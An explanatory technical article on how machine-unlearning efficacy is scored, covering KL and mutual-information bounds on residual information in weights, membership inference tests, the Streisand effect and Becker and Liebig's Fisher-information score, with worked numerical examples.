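# Unlearning efficacy scores: what information-theoretic and uncertainty-based measures of forgetting actually measure

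## What unlearning is supposed to achieve and why it needs a score

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the demand comes from privacy law, such as Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) point out in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* that deleting a record from a database is not enough, because attackers can extract traces of it from a neural network trained on it. Engineers also want to remove mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples. In each case, somebody has to judge whether the removal worked. An efficacy score is meant to help by measuring how much influence of the deleted data, or information about it, remains in the model.

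Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using 100 images of each digit, and then tried to make the networks forget some of the 3s. Suppose the networks must forget fifty of them. Those fifty images are the forget set, and the other 950, including the remaining fifty 3s, are the retain set. The original model is trained on all 1,000 images. An unlearning method changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

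Most experiments use one of two kinds of forget set, which *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) calls class-wise and random forgetting. Class-wise forgetting removes every example of a class, here all hundred 3s, while random forgetting removes examples picked from all the classes. Removing fifty of the hundred 3s falls somewhere in between.

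### Exact and approximate methods

A model retrained without the fifty images needs no efficacy score, because the images never influenced its weights. Becker and Liebig also exempt from evaluation any method that provably matches retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, calls such methods exact unlearning. It describes one, SISA, that avoids retraining the whole model by dividing the data into shards and confining each example's influence to its own shard. Retraining a large network for every deletion request takes a lot of computation, and SISA saves none of it if the forget set includes examples from every shard.

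Approximate methods start from the original model and alter it with little compute. Some come with a proof that the result is close to retraining, usually under assumptions that don't hold for deep networks. The rest have no proof, and there is reason to doubt them because each training step depends on the weights left by earlier steps. Graves and colleagues give the example of a model trained on three batches of data in turn. Subtracting the change made by the second batch doesn't produce the model that training on only the first and third would have, because the third batch would have made a different change without the second before it. The size of this effect in a given network has to be measured.

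Eight approximate methods recur as test cases. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 methods, describe all of these except amnesiac unlearning, which comes from Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh:

- Fine-tuning goes on training the original model on the retain set alone, in the hope that the rest fades.
- Gradient ascent runs training steps backwards on the forget set, so that the error there grows.
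- Random labels trains the model further with randomly drawn labels on the forget set.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, and adds least to those that matter most for the retain set.
- Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the stored weight changes of every training batch that contained a forget-set example.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to agree with it on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
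- SalUn finds the weights most relevant to the forget set and applies random-label training mainly to those.
- Bad Teacher trains a copy to imitate the original model on the retain set and a randomly initialised network on the forget set.

### Efficacy, fidelity, efficiency

Becker and Liebig distinguish three goals of unlearning. Efficacy means the unlearned model should hold as little information as possible about the forget set, fidelity means it should still perform well on the retain set, and efficiency means unlearning should take less compute than retraining. They insist on scoring efficacy separately. A method can improve a combined score of efficacy and fidelity by performing better on the retain set without removing any information about the forget set.

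Contestants in a 2023 competition had to erase some users' photographs from a network that guesses age from faces. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final score multiplied a measure of forgetting by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on both the retain set and test data. The score could therefore rise without further forgetting. For example, raising only the retain-set accuracy from 90% to 99% of the retrained model's would increase the score by a tenth.

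The organisers had a case too, since a contest needs one ranking and a wrecked model forgets everything. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, note that overwriting all the weights with a constant satisfies their definition of forgetting perfectly. An efficacy figure therefore means little without a measure of fidelity. The digit experiment came close to this extreme. After amnesiac unlearning of fifty 3s, accuracy on the other 950 images was 11%, about chance for ten digits. Training used batches of 32, and a random batch of 32 from these 1,000 images contains at least one of the fifty about four times in five, so the method undid most of the training.

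### What an evaluator can look at

Some tests need only the model's outputs (black-box access), while others need its weights or internal features (white-box access). The difference matters because outputs are easy to manipulate. Deleting the output unit for the digit 3 stops the network from ever predicting "3" but leaves every layer underneath unchanged. Golatkar and colleagues therefore define forgetting in terms of what an attacker with access to the weights could learn about the forgotten data.

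The usual black-box test is a membership inference attack, a method for inferring from a model whether a given example was in its training data. It relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. In a simple version, Cadet and colleagues compute the unlearned model's loss (its error measure) on the forget set and on an equal number of images that no model trained on. They then use a small classifier to distinguish the two groups from the losses alone. Accuracy near 1.0 means that the forget set is still distinguishable, and 0.5 is chance. Becker and Liebig consider a failed attack necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning, since the attack may have been a poor one and a better one may be developed later.

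Chance can affect the results during both training and unlearning. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data into random batches, so two runs on the same 1,000 images produce different original models. The training seed is the number that fixes those choices. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish it from the unlearning seed, which fixes the random choices an unlearning method makes when it runs on an existing model. Fisher forgetting draws new noise with each unlearning seed. Amnesiac unlearning only subtracts stored numbers, so it always returns the same result for a given original model, and measuring how much its results vary requires training more original models. Becker and Liebig trained twenty per dataset. Retraining also depends on the seed, so "the retrained model" is shorthand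 for a range of models, one per seed.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. If a network is given an image of a smudged 3 and assigns probability 0.5 to "3" and 0.5 to "8", the entropy of its answer is 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if the network is fully certain.

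KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the unlearned model gives the smudged image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the retrained model gives it 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits. The order matters, since swapping the two models gives about 0.74 bits.

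Mutual information is how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose we shuffle the fifty forgotten 3s together with the fifty retained ones and draw one image at random. Let $Y$ be the group it came from. Before we look at the network, $Y$ has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that a feature inside the network switches on for 90% of the forgotten images and 10% of the retained ones. Knowing whether the feature is on reduces the entropy of $Y$ to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. This matches the KL figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the probabilities for $Y$ after seeing the feature and those before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

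Mutual information is defined only between quantities that vary, but a trained network is a fixed list of numbers, which causes trouble for several scores. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that talk of the information "in" a set of weights has confused people. Interpreting such a score requires knowing what is treated as random, which might be the image, the choice of forget set or the seed.

### Two targets

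Becker and Liebig want the unlearned model to hold as little information as possible about the forget set, but they also treat retraining as the optimal solution. These are different targets, and their accuracy figures on the forgotten 3s show how much the two can differ.

| 3s removed (of 100) | Original | Retrained | Amnesiac unlearning | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
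| 25 | 100% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 100% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When fifty 3s are removed from the training data, the retrained network still classifies 44 or 45 of them correctly, because it was trained on fifty other 3s that look similar. Judged by accuracy, unlearning therefore only has to undo the original model's success on five or six images. Amnesiac unlearning reduced accuracy to zero, 89 points below the retrained model, while the original model was only 11 points above it. This is over-unlearning: the model now responds to the forget set less than a retrained model would. Fisher forgetting left every forgotten 3 correctly classified, which Becker and Liebig call undesirable in general. That objection does not apply when only ten images are removed, because the retrained network also classifies all ten correctly. However,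 this match in accuracy does not prove that Fisher forgetting removed anything.

Golatkar and colleagues illustrate the principle with faces. Anyone can infer that a deleted photograph of a face probably showed two eyes, so unlearning only has to remove information that an attacker could not have worked out from the retain set.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the other target precise too. It defines untraining as matching a model trained without the forget set, and unlearning as matching a model trained without any example of the concept that the forget set illustrates, which here means a network trained without any 3s. When the forget set is fifty 3s, the first reference model scores 89% on it and the second scores 0%. If the forget set contains every 3, the two reference models are the same, so class-wise experiments,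 which are very common, cannot distinguish the two targets.

The right target depends on the purpose, according to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023). For removing a harmful bias, the model should get the forget set wrong as often as possible. For privacy, the error should be only as high as a retrained model's, because if a network reads other 3s well and fails on exactly these fifty, its errors reveal which fifty somebody asked to delete. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) treats the two targets as one, defining success as accuracy no better than random guessing or than the model's ordinary performance on unseen data. For the fifty 3s, these levels are roughly 10% and 89%.

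*Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely people use the word "unlearning" for language models, firmly supports using the retrained model as the defining reference. Kurmanji and colleagues summarise two objections from critics of that reference. First, training on two datasets with no example in common can produce nearly identical weights, so arriving at the retrained weights does not prove that anything was forgotten. Second, retraining with slightly different settings gives a different model, so failing to match one particular retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed.

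*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) raises a third objection. They trained language models on the same four datasets one after another, changing only the position of the dataset they would later unlearn. Without that dataset, the remaining sequence is always the same, so all four orderings share one retrained target. Yet gradient ascent and two related methods produced different models depending on the ordering, and the drop in accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 20% between orderings. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target is ill-posed for methods that use only the forget set, but the result seems to count more against those methods than against the target.

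Designing an efficacy score means choosing whether more forgetting is always better or the retrained model is the target, even if the designers don't state the choice. Becker and Liebig's score, based on Fisher information, treats lower as better all the way down to zero, so it can't show when a model has gone past the retrained one. A score that measures distance from the retrained model can register that overshoot, but it requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

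## Bounds on the information that weights hold about deleted data

Golatkar and colleagues give an upper bound, in nats, on how much an attacker with access to the weights after unlearning could still learn about the forget set. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) then bounds how much an attacker could learn from the outputs alone.

### Making one dataset and one network random

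*Forgetting Outside the Box* notes in a footnote that mutual information is hard to define when the data are fixed values, and relies on two earlier papers to address this. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) chooses two probability distributions over the weights, one before seeing the training data and one after, and defines the information in the weights as the KL divergence between them. The second distribution spreads around the trained weights about as widely as the loss allows, so a weight that tolerates large random changes holds little information. The choice of distributions is arbitrary, and the paper compares it to choosing a unit of measurement. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) says that noise can control how much information the weights hold, from potentially the whole dataset with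 no noise to nothing with enough noise.

The unlearning bound treats three things as random:

- The forget set. The retain set stays fixed, but the fifty forgotten 3s could have been fifty other 3s, and the attacker wants to know something about the ones the network actually trained on.
- The training seed.
- The noise that the unlearning method adds to the weights.

If the forget set were not random, the attacker would have nothing to find out. The bound is usually infinite without the noise, as the arithmetic below shows.

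### Readout functions and the reference function

A readout function $f$ is anything an attacker computes from the weights. It might be the error rate on the fifty 3s, the network's confidence on them, or the number of epochs (passes through the training data) the network needs to learn them again. A scrubbing function $S$ is the unlearning method, seen as a map from old weights to new ones. Golatkar and colleagues call $S$ optimal for a readout $f$ if some reference function $S_0$, which does not depend on the forget set, satisfies

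$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0.$$

Here $D$ is the full training set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The first distribution is over models trained on $D$ and then scrubbed. The second is over models trained only on $D_r$ and then passed through $S_0$, which in the experiments just adds noise the same way $S$ does.

If $S_0$ could depend on the forget set, a method that removed nothing could satisfy the definition. $S$ could leave the weights unchanged, and $S_0$ could discard the retrained weights and train again on the full dataset. The two distributions would then match.

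In practice the divergence isn't zero, and its size limits what the attacker can learn. Let $Y$ be any attribute of the forget set $D_f$, such as how many of the fifty 3s one particular person wrote. Proposition 1 of *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* is

$$I(Y; f(S(w)))\le \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the possible forget sets.

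The proof starts from the data processing inequality, which states that computing something from a variable cannot add information about the variable's source. The attribute $Y$ affects the readout only through the forget set, so the readout holds at most as much information about $Y$ as about the forget set.

That leaves the information about the forget set to bound. Write $Z$ for the readout. By definition, $I(D_f;Z)$ is the average divergence between the distribution of $Z$ for one forget set and $p(Z)$, the distribution over all possible forget sets. Nobody knows $p(Z)$, so the proof replaces it with the reference distribution $r(Z)$ that $S_0$ produces. Because $r$ is the same for every forget set, the replacement changes the value by an exact amount:

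$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(Z\mid D_f)\,\|\,r(Z))\big]=I(D_f;Z)+\mathrm{KL}(p(Z)\,\|\,r(Z)).$$

The last term is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the mutual information. The printed proof in *Eternal Sunshine* omits this term, but *Forgetting Outside the Box* includes it. The term is also the slack in the bound, and it measures how far the scrubbed models, taken together across forget sets, are from the reference models.

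An evaluator doesn't know which readout an attacker will use, so a useful bound has to cover all of them. If $o$ stands for the scrubbed network's outputs on a fixed set of query images, then

$$I(Y;o)\;\le\; I(D_f;o)\;\le\; I(D_f;S(w)).$$

The left side is the information the attacker recovers about the attribute, the middle is all the information the outputs hold about the forget set, and the right side is all the information the weights hold about it. Both steps use the data processing inequality again, since the outputs depend on $Y$ only through the forget set and on the forget set only through the weights. KL divergence obeys a similar rule. Applying the same readout to two groups of models never increases the divergence between them, because the readout can map different weights to the same value but cannot map equal weights to different values. A bound on the divergence between the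 two groups' weights therefore holds for every possible readout.

### Pairing models by seed

Computing the divergence between the weights directly would take the full distribution of trained weights over seeds, both with and without the forget set. That is out of reach for a deep network, although some later scores estimate simpler distributions by retraining many times. Golatkar and colleagues instead compare models in pairs. Each pair shares a seed $\epsilon$, so both models start from the same weights and follow the same sampling order. The local forgetting bound is

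$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)\le \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D,\epsilon)\,\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r,\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

The inequality holds because hiding the seed from an attacker cannot increase the divergence. Seeds have the same distribution whether or not the forget set was in the training data, so a seed alone reveals nothing, and the divergence for seed and weights together is exactly the right-hand side.

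Pairing runs by seed can make the bound much larger than the true divergence. Suppose training on all the data gives a weight the value 1.0 with one seed and 1.2 with another, while training on the retain set gives 1.2 and 1.0 with the same two seeds. The two distributions over seeds are identical, so the true divergence is zero. But the weights within each pair differ by 0.2, so the bound is positive.

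The bound is therefore useful only if training is stable, meaning that removing the forget set barely changes the weights reached from a given seed. To make training more stable, Golatkar and colleagues start both runs from the same pretrained network, which gives the weights less time to diverge. They report that this greatly improves the bound, but the bound then doesn't cover anything the network learned in pretraining.

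With Gaussian noise the bound takes a simple form. Suppose $S$ shifts the weights by a deterministic rule $h$ and adds noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and $S_0$ adds the same noise to the retrained weights. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights that one seed gives with and without the forget set, the right-hand side becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[(h(w)-w')^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(w)-w')\big].$$

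The formula is easiest to check for one weight, with scrubbed value $a$, retrained value $b$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. At a point $x$, the log ratio of the scrubbed density to the retrained density is $[(x-b)^2-(x-a)^2]/2\sigma^2$. Over draws of $x$ around $a$, the first square averages $\sigma^2+(a-b)^2$ and the second averages $\sigma^2$, so the log ratio averages $(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2$. With $a=1.0$ and $b=1.2$, this is $0.04/0.02=2$ nats when $\sigma=0.1$ and $0.04/0.32=0.125$ nats when $\sigma=0.4$.

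Suppose an observer receives one noisy weight, which is equally likely to come from either model, and picks the model whose value is nearer. The observer is right 84% of the time at 2 nats and 60% of the time at 0.125 nats.

With independent noise, the contributions add up across weights. A million weights that each differ by 0.001, under noise of 0.1, come to 50 nats. Values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because *Forgetting Outside the Box* prints the Gaussian formula without the factor of one half, which would turn the 2 nats into 4.

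### An upper bound that depends on the noise

The 2 nats are an upper bound on the information the weight holds about the forget set, and the true amount may be lower. If every possible forget set had led to the same scrubbed value of 1.0, the weight would carry no information about which images were in the forget set, yet the bound would still be 2 nats. A reference function that subtracted 0.2 from the retrained weight before adding noise would bring the bound to zero, and the definition allows this because the 0.2 doesn't depend on the forget set. A low value therefore guarantees that the weight holds little information about the deleted data, but a high value may only reflect that scrubbed models differ from retrained ones in a way that reveals that a deletion took place and nothing about the deleted data.

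The bound also depends on noise that the engineer chooses. Neither the scrubbed value nor the retrained value changed between the 2-nat bound and the 0.125-nat bound. As the noise shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit unless the method produces exactly the retrained weights. Fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random labels don't add this noise, and Golatkar and colleagues give no bound for them. Methods that come with a proof still use the same logic. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) adds equal Gaussian noise to the unlearned and retrained models, and notes that a test can tell them apart if the shift between them is too large relative to the noise.

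Enough noise brings the bound as close to zero as anyone likes, and so does replacing all the weights with a constant. The authors' reply is to minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_{D_r}(S(w))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big),$$

where $L_{D_r}$ is the loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets how much loss a nat is worth. In the one-weight example, suppose that noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the retain loss by $\sigma^2/2$. Noise of 0.1 then costs 0.005 in loss, and noise of 0.4 costs 0.08. Minimising the sum picks the smaller noise if $\lambda$ is 0.0025 and the larger if it is 0.64. With many weights, the best place for noise is wherever the retain loss is least sensitive to it, which is the idea behind Fisher forgetting.

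This is a good answer for someone designing an unlearning method, because constant weights would have a very high retain loss. It is less helpful to an evaluator because the theory doesn't fix $\lambda$. Two methods with different bounds and different retain losses may be at different points on the same trade-off.

### Why outputs give away less, and how an attacker gets more

The data processing inequality guarantees that outputs hold no more information than weights. *Forgetting Outside the Box* explains why the bound computed for outputs should be much smaller than the one for weights. When the noise is small, the outputs are roughly a linear function of the weights, so they are Gaussian too, and the same formula applies with differences in output in place of differences in weight. The bound then scales with the number of queries, which is far smaller than the number of weights. Large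 networks also have many directions in which the weights can move without changing any output (the null space), and differences in those directions do not add to the bound.

A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose the weights are 1.0 and 1.0 after scrubbing and 1.2 and 0.8 after retraining, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each. The bound on the weights is then 4 nats. If the network returns the sum of the weights for one query, the mean output is 2.0 for both models, and the bound for this output is zero. If it returns their difference for another query, the mean outputs are 0.0 and 0.4 with a noise variance of 0.02, and the bound is $0.16/0.04=4$ nats, the same as for the weights.

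Golatkar and colleagues therefore warn that a lot of information can leak even when outputs are similar. The amount depends on the gap between outputs relative to the noise that reaches them. An attacker can craft a query on which the output hardly depends on the weights, so that the noise almost vanishes and even a small gap is large relative to it. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to 0.005 nats under output noise of 0.1, but 50 nats under output noise of 0.001. In their experiments, an attacker could extract much more information by querying with images from the forget set than with other images.

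*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning by showing that slightly altered forget-set images can distinguish unlearned from retrained models even when the two meet a formal standard of similarity. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for over 7% of the forget set the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model would miss. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the formal standard allows a small difference between the models, which the altered images reveal.

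An attacker with the weights can also ignore the outputs altogether. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a language model's last layer can reduce the information in its output to zero while the hidden states underneath keep as much as one likes. In one of their tests an unlearned model gave 2004 as the answer to a question whose correct answer was 2005. A small decoder trained on the hidden states of an earlier layer still produced 2005. (What varies in their theorem is the answer from one prompt to the next, not the forget set, so their quantities aren't comparable with the bounds above.)

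For the same reason, Golatkar and colleagues do not count adding noise to the outputs or hiding a class as proper forgetting. They scrub the weights and use the output bound only for an attacker who can make a limited number of queries. They leave open whether unlimited queries would reveal everything the weights hold.

### The bounds in experiments

The theory works well on a small problem. Golatkar and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, 100 times with different seeds and then removed one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. The scrubbed weights had almost the same distribution as the retrained weights and held less than 1 nat of information about the removed cluster.

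They then tested a small convolutional network on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10 (faces of ten celebrities). For each dataset, they pretrained the network on a separate dataset of 100 classes, and removed either 100 images of one class or the whole class. They computed the bound for Fisher forgetting and for variational forgetting, a variant that finds the noise by optimisation. In the table, "error" is the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong.

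| Forget set | Retrained: error | Fisher: error | Fisher: bound (nats) | Variational: error | Variational: bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 15.3% | 8.0% | 3,300 | 8.0% | 3,000 |
| Lacuna-10, whole class | 100% | 100% | 13,200 | 100% | 12,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 19.3% | 23.3% | 33,400 | 6.3% | 21,600 |
| CIFAR-10, whole class | 100% | 100% | 458,100 | 100% | 371,500 |

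These bounds are far too large to rule out much. Even the smallest value in the table is compatible with an attacker learning anything from nothing to every label, since recording one of ten possible labels for each of 100 images takes only 230 nats.

The bounds are also unreliable for ranking the two methods. When the task was to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, variational forgetting had the lower bound, but its error on those images was 13 points below the retrained model's, while Fisher forgetting's error was within 4 points of it. The Fisher bound for this task also has a standard deviation of 16,700 nats over three seeds. Although the local forgetting bound is an average over seeds, it was computed with only one, according to the paper's appendix.

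Other patterns do fit the theory. With $\lambda$ fixed, the bound rose as the number of images to forget increased from one to a whole class of 404.

For methods without a bound, Golatkar and colleagues rely on specific readouts instead. Some of these methods looked successful when judged by error on the forget set. When the task was to forget a whole Lacuna-10 class, gradient ascent reached 100% error and random labels 90%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. But networks scrubbed by either method relearned the class very quickly when trained again on the full dataset, which suggests that most of the information had stayed in the weights. Networks scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needs. Some of that delay may come from damage to the networks, since the noise also raised error on the retain set from zero to between 2% and 9%.

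*Forgetting Outside the Box* reduced the damage by moving the weights before adding noise. The method approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, uses this to predict where retraining would have ended, and shifts the weights there. It then needs less noise to cover the remaining gap. In tests on 500-image versions of both datasets, with 25 images to forget, it beat Fisher forgetting on every readout. At the same test error, the bound for a single query was orders of magnitude below the bound for the weights.

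The small datasets were necessary because a naive version of the method stores a square matrix whose side length is the number of retained images times the number of classes. For the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, that matrix would have about 250 billion entries.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, handled a larger network, ResNet-50, by assuming that nobody will ask to delete some of the training data. They train the core weights only on those data. The deletable data affect a separate set of weights that enter the model linearly, so the loss has a single minimum in those weights, and the final weights depend much less on the path that training took. Their bound on the remaining information falls with more noise and a longer unlearning step, and rises with the number of weights and the fraction of data to forget. They still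 describe efficient removal of information from ordinary deep networks as an unsolved problem.

### The Streisand effect

Golatkar and colleagues use the name "Streisand effect" for unlearning that makes the forget set more noticeable. The name comes from a 2003 lawsuit in which the singer Barbra Streisand tried to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a public collection. The lawsuit made the photograph famous.

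A plot of the entropy of the networks' outputs shows that the original model was very confident on the forget set, as it was on the rest of its training data. A retrained model was less confident, but still more confident than if it were guessing. After unlearning with random labels, the entropy on the forget set clustered near 3.3 bits, the level of pure guessing among ten classes. A network that had never seen those images would not be that uncertain about them, so an attacker could identify them by looking for unusually uncertain outputs. Fisher and variational forgetting gave entropies closer to the retrained model's.

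Confidently wrong answers can have the same effect as guessing. *LoTUS* (2025) discusses a method that makes predictions on the forget set as wrong as possible. It notes that forget-set accuracy can be misleading for this method, while a measure of divergence between output distributions penalises these wrong predictions. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) makes a similar point about random forget sets, on which a retrained model should do about as well as on test data.

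Fisher forgetting also risks the Streisand effect, according to *Forgetting Outside the Box*. The paper trains a membership inference attack to distinguish retain-set images from test images by the entropy of the model's outputs, then applies it to the forget set. The attack should label forget-set images as training data about as often as it does for a retrained model. A higher rate means that traces of training remain, and a lower one can point to the Streisand effect.

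## The Fisher-information efficacy score

Bounding the information in the weights requires adding noise and, in practice, retraining a model for comparison. Becker and Liebig wanted a score that an engineer could compute for any unlearning method using only the unlearned model and the forget set, with less computation than retraining. They based it on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of some data depends on a model's parameters.

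### From the Fisher matrix to the score

Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to label $y$ for image $x$. The Fisher information matrix for a dataset $D$ is

$$\mathcal I(\theta;D)=\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\frac{\partial^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^T}\Big].$$

The Fisher information matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. A diagonal entry pairs a weight with itself and measures how sharply the log-probability of the labels curves as that weight changes.

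The network that Becker and Liebig trained on handwritten digits has more than half a million weights, so its full matrix would have over 300 billion entries. They keep only the diagonal and replace each second derivative with a squared first derivative:

$$\mathcal I_i(\theta;D)\approx\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2.$$

If the labels came from the network's predictions, the two versions would agree on average, apart from the division by the number of images. Becker and Liebig instead use the labels in the dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher information.

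Adding up the diagonal gives the trace, $\imath(\theta;D)=\sum_i\mathcal I_i(\theta;D)$. It equals the squared length of the gradient for one image, averaged over all the images. The score is its reciprocal:

$$\text{efficacy}(\theta;D)=\frac{1}{\imath(\theta;D)}.$$

The score is infinite if the trace is zero, and approaches zero only as the trace grows without limit. Despite the name, a lower score is meant to be better, and zero is ideal. Becker and Liebig expect even a retrained network to score above zero in most cases, because it can learn about the forgotten images from similar ones in the retain set. They acknowledge that the best achievable value is hard to determine, and offer the score as a way to compare unlearning methods.

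The reciprocal makes the score's direction easy to get wrong. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* says that successful unlearning should reduce the Fisher information, but under Becker and Liebig's formula that would raise the score and count as a worse result. The score agrees with TruVRF, a test that fine-tunes a model on the forget set and takes large weight changes as a sign of forgetting, because a larger gradient means a larger first step of fine-tuning. The survey nevertheless contrasts the two. Becker and Liebig's wording adds to the confusion, because they call the trace both the amount of information in the weights and the weights' epistemic uncertainty, yet want unlearning to lower the information and raise the uncertainty.

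### One weight and one example

A very small case makes it clear what the score responds to. Take a logistic model with a single weight $w$, which for an input of 1 gives label 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The forget set is one example with input 1 and label 1. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $1-p$, so the trace is $(1-p)^2$ and the score is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}=(1+e^{w})^2.$$

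| Weight | Probability of the correct label | Loss (nats) | Trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | about 3,090 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The score changed because of how badly the model fits the example. With a weight of 4, the model is almost certain of the correct label, so a small change in the weight hardly affects the log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability is close to its maximum when the weight is −4, where the model is almost certain of the wrong label.

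The score doesn't depend on whether the example was in the training data. The model could have reached a weight of 4 by training on this example or on a thousand others like it, and would get the same score either way. A model that is confidently wrong also gets the best of the three scores, ahead of the model with a weight of 0, which is only guessing, so over-unlearning can look like success.

The score is much more sensitive to the weight when the probability of the correct label is high. Moving the weight from 4 to 3.5 lowers that probability only from 0.982 to 0.971, but cuts the score from about 3,090 to 1,160. Moving the weight from 0 to −4 lowers the score only from 4 to 1.04.

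Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* that the score measures how sensitive the weights are to the data, which does not directly address how confident the model's predictions are. In the one-weight model, the score depends only on $p$, so the two are the same thing. But Shi and colleagues are concerned with images that a model gets wrong while still treating the correct label as plausible. After they fine-tuned a network to forget a tenth of CIFAR-10, it misclassified 192 forget-set images. For 112 of those, the correct label was still in the set of plausible labels that a standard statistical procedure derives from the network's probabilities. The one-weight score would barely register such cases, since it is 3.3 if the correct label has a probability of 0.45 and 1.02 if the probability is 0.01.

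For several images, the trace is the average of their squared gradients, and the score is the reciprocal of the trace. The score is therefore the harmonic mean of the images' individual scores, so the worst-fitted images dominate it. If 99 images each score 3,090 and one scores 1.04, the score for all hundred is about 100.

In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the sizes of the weights and of the signals between layers, so the score is no longer a function of $p$ alone and can fall far below 1.

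### A cheaper upper bound

Computing the trace requires a separate gradient for every image in the forget set. Becker and Liebig show that the gradient of the average loss, which ordinary training computes anyway, gives an upper bound on the score. Let $g_{k,i}$ be the derivative of the log-probability for image $k$ with respect to weight $i$, let $n$ be the number of images, and let $\mathcal L$ be the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $\big(\sum_k g_{k,i}\big)^2\le n\sum_k g_{k,i}^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ and adding up over the weights gives

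$$\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta,D)\|_2^2=\sum_i\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_k g_{k,i}\Big)^2\le\sum_i\frac1n\sum_k g_{k,i}^2=\imath(\theta;D).$$

Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality, so the score is at most $1/\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta,D)\|_2^2$.

Becker and Liebig compare the computational requirements as follows, where $m$ is the number of weights, $F$ is the compute needed to run the network on one image and $G$ is the compute needed to calculate a gradient.

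| Quantity | Order of the cost |
|---|---|
| Full Fisher matrix | $nF+nGm^2$ |
| Trace from squared gradients | $nF+nGm$ |
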